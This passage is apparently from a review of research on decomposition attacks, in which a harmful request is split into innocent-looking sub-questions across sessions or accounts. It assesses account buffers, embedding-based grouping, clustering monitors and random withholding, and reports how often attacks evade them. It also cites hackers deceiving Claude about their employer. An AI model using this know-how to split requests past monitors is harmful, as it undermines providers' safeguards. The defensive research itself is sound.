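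Developers could narrow the uncertainty by reporting figures from records they already hold, such as how often users who are refused a task go on to request parts of it from the same account, and how often they get answers. These figures would miss attackers who never make the full request or who send the parts from different accounts.

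## What monitoring across requests can and cannot do

If no single sub-question reveals an attacker's purpose, a monitor can judge several of them together. It has to work out which requests belong together, ideally because one person sent them, and then tell a harmful set from an innocent one. It can fail at either step. For example, someone who asks about the Danube, a latitude and an old university may be trying to obtain the forbidden name "Vienna", or may be planning a holiday.

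### A buffer of suspicious prompts

Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one account, which leaves only the second job. The simplest monitor would show a classifier the user's latest prompts. But a classifier can take in only a limited number at once, about 30 by their estimate, so older evidence soon drops out. Their buffer keeps the most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent ones:

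1. A version of Llama Guard trained on examples of the attack scores each prompt by itself.
2. The 30 highest-scoring prompts from the user's whole history stay in the buffer, in order of suspicion.
3. At each new request, a second classifier receives the buffer and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is "harmful", the provider refuses that user's later requests.

In tests on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the second classifier was Llama 3 70B. With the much smaller Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a model that can reason over many prompts.

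When 1 prompt in 100 was harmful and the threshold was set to catch 90% of cases, 87% of the buffer's flags were still false, compared with 98.5% for the single-prompt classifier. At that threshold, the buffer's share stayed between 81% and 87% across all the mixtures tested. The paper labels this share "FPR", but it is the proportion of flags that are false, not the proportion of innocent users who get flagged.

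The results for the rarest harmful prompts are hard to interpret. If the simulated histories never exceeded 400 prompts and only 1 prompt in 4,000 was harmful, over nine in ten of the "attackers" would have sent nothing harmful. A monitor could then catch 90% of the "attackers" only by flagging most users.

A flag cuts the user off, and more than four in five of the people blocked in these tests would have been innocent. The buffer seems better suited to choosing which accounts get a slower, more careful check.

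### Finding requests that share an aim

If the provider can't rely on accounts, it has to find related requests by their content. Ordinary measures of similarity are a poor guide to which requests belong together. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in questions that share few words, while three strangers might ask almost the same question about batteries for unrelated reasons.

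*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* proposes a search model for this purpose. It is an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. The researchers trained it to give similar lists to sub-questions from the same task, even when their topics differ. For each new request, the model retrieves the closest stored requests. A guard model then receives the new and retrieved requests together, infers what task they probably serve, and labels it harmful or harmless.

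The test used 2,005 reworded sub-questions from 334 tasks, half of them harmful. On average, the search model's ten closest matches included 65% of the other sub-questions from the same task. For the best general-purpose model, the figure was 59%, although that model was more than 25 times larger. The table shows the results for four guard models given the five closest matches.

| Guard model | Sub-questions from harmful tasks flagged | Sub-questions from harmless tasks flagged |
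|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 9.0% |

Context helps detection. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 76.5% of the sub-questions from harmful tasks, but only 49.5% when it had just one retrieved match. The largest guard model flagged harmless users least often, but it also missed the most sub-questions from harmful tasks.

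The researchers also tested the guard models with perfect grouping, giving them sub-questions that came from the same task. Llama 3.1 8B then flagged 77.5% of the harmful cases and, by the paper's figures, about 5% of the harmless ones. Better search would therefore mainly reduce the number of harmless users who are flagged. Most of the missed attacks come from the second step, judging the grouped sub-questions.

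More than half of the test sub-questions came from harmful tasks, a far higher share than in real traffic. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and Llama's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the requests it flagged would be harmful.

A larger bank makes the grouping harder too. When the researchers hid the sub-questions among 50,000 real user queries, the closest match came from the right task 95.7% of the time. Adding five look-alikes from other tasks for each sub-question cut this to 77.2%. The researchers picked the look-alikes with their own search model to make the test hard for it. In the most crowded version, the five search models found a correct closest match for only 51% to 62% of harmful sub-questions, against 88% to 96% of harmless ones. The researchers didn't run the guard models on this larger bank, so the error rates in the table are probably too low.

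### Monitoring live traffic across accounts

Comparing every new request with every earlier one would be too slow for a large service. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups requests into clusters as they arrive. An ordinary monitor scores how suspicious each request is, and the system adds the request to the cluster it most resembles. If a cluster collects several moderately suspicious requests from different accounts, a language model examines them together.

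They tested the monitor on difficult hacking exercises that one agent had divided among others, mixed into harmless traffic. It caught the attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Early detection matters because an agent does more damage with each step. However, the advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and the tests had at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, far fewer than a real provider would have.

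*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account information. The researchers point out that a model trained to group the scattered pieces of an attack may also group requests from innocent people interested in related topics, so their system checks it with a second, untrained embedding model. On their own data, the system recognised more than 76% of malicious aims while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

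That is much better than the other monitors, but TwinGate failed in a later test with the same lead author. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* tested it on programming tasks in which innocent users request the same pieces of code as the attacker. At the threshold chosen to limit false alarms, TwinGate blocked nothing. Other settings that allowed the innocent requests for the same code blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests. TwinGate had not been trained on these tasks, which may explain part of the failure. Its original harmless examples also came from general collections of instructions, so it could have done well in the original test partly by recognising dangerous subjects.

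The same test covered seven other defences, including an adaptation of the clustering monitor. The researchers allowed each one to refuse at most 1% of innocent requests for the same code and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On the main set of tasks, 97.6% of attacks succeeded against the best defence within those limits.

### What the requests cannot reveal

The paper also proves that part of this problem would remain no matter how good the monitor became. Suppose three accounts that the provider can't link each send one question. One asks which river runs through the city where the powers met in 1814, another asks for the city's latitude, and the third asks when its university was founded. One person may be collecting all three answers to work out the forbidden name, or three students may each want one fact, and the provider can't tell which.

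Suppose separate users ask three innocuous questions. In the first case they pool the answers to complete an attack, and in the second they don't. The provider receives the same requests from the same accounts in the same order in both cases, so this record alone can't establish whether the users are pooling their answers. Any monitor that relies on it will make the same decisions in both cases, apart from random variation, and if it allows all three questions, the attack in the first case succeeds.

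Extra analysis of the same record doesn't help. The provider could draft the answers first, compute embeddings or ask another model for a suspicion score, but the results would be the same in both cases.

This limits what a provider can infer, but monitoring can still be useful. The proof shows that both explanations are possible, not that they are equally likely. If ordinary users almost never ask for a certain combination of facts, a provider could reasonably treat it as suspicious. But that judgement rests on an assumption about ordinary users that the provider can't confirm from the requests alone. The result also doesn't apply when the provider can reliably link the accounts.

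The experiments also show that recognising a request is different from knowing where its answer will go. Five of the eight scoring methods distinguished requests for the relevant code from unrelated requests almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. When the researchers compared the attacker's requests with innocent ones for the same code, the AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. Before this comparison, they had to delete a stock phrase that their procedure had added to the innocent requests. The innocent requests were synthetic, so the two kinds may be easier to tell apart in real traffic.

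An idealised monitor that was given exactly which piece of code each request would supply could stop every attack only by refusing about 22% of the innocent requests for the same code. A monitor that was also given who would combine the answers could stop every attack without refusing any innocent requests.

### Withholding answers at random

A provider that can't tell attackers from students could limit how much anyone learns. Glukhov and colleagues take this idea from differential privacy, which adds noise to answers about a database so they reveal little about any one person in it. In their version, the provider returns the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns nothing.

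Let *L* be the most that an attacker could expect to learn from one answer, in the leakage measure they used for the WMDP questions, and let ε be the amount the provider will tolerate. The provider sets

*t* = ε / *L*,

or *t* = 1 if *L* is already below ε. The expected leakage is then at most *t* × *L* = ε. But the student also gets an answer only a fraction *t* of the time. If an empty reply is worth nothing, the model's expected usefulness falls to the same fraction of what it was. With *L* = 1.2 and ε = 0.3, the provider answers one question in four, and the student loses three-quarters of the benefit.

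Decomposition forces the provider to answer fewer questions because the leakage from separate answers adds up. To keep the total leakage from six answers within 0.3, the provider can allow only 0.05 for each, which means answering about one question in 24. This assumes that the answers don't reveal more in combination than they do separately. When they do, the proof needs an extra term. The provider also has to decide how many questions one person can ask, which again requires knowing who is asking.

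The exact proportion applies only to random withholding, and a more selective method could do better. A second theorem covers every method that keeps leakage below ε. It caps what harmless users can learn too, but the cap is loose when the knowledge they want has little to do with the forbidden knowledge. Such a method might therefore have to limit answers about the Danube but not answers about sourdough.

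In practice, nobody can calculate *L* for every possible question and every attacker's prior knowledge. The theorems are more useful for explaining why a guarantee against leakage involves a trade-off than for setting *t* on a real service.

### Information from outside the requests

Better protection therefore depends on evidence from outside the text of the requests, or on limits to what people can do with the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* suggests several ways to get such evidence and set such limits, but notes that they restrict access and that attackers may still get around them.

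Reliable identity would help most with the first job, grouping. A provider could use payment records, an account's reputation, or credentials that prove something about a person without revealing who they are. Brown and colleagues suggest the identity checks that banks must run on their customers as a possible model, and argue that stronger checks would make monitors like their buffer more useful. Such checks would burden everyone who has a good reason to stay anonymous or lacks the right documents.

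*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* warns that its method of linking requests would require a provider to store and search sensitive conversations, which raises questions about consent, how long to keep the records, who may see them and who audits their use. The provider would still have no record of what the same person asked a competitor's model.

Authorisation for sensitive uses reduces some of the guesswork in the second job. A provider could give detailed help with certain laboratory methods or hacking tools only to people whose work it has verified, and only for that work. The verification has to come from outside the conversation, since the hackers in Anthropic's espionage case told Claude that they worked for security firms. Students, independent researchers and small companies would probably find it hardest to qualify, and somebody would have to decide who does.

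Controlling how outputs are used works best for agents. A provider can restrict an agent's tools or run its code in a sandbox, a closed environment where the code can't affect outside systems. The provider can then check what the agent's actions do in combination, which may reveal more than the separate requests did. These controls give users less freedom to run the results on their own machines and let the provider observe more of their work. Text answers are harder to control because the provider can't restrict what a user combines them with.
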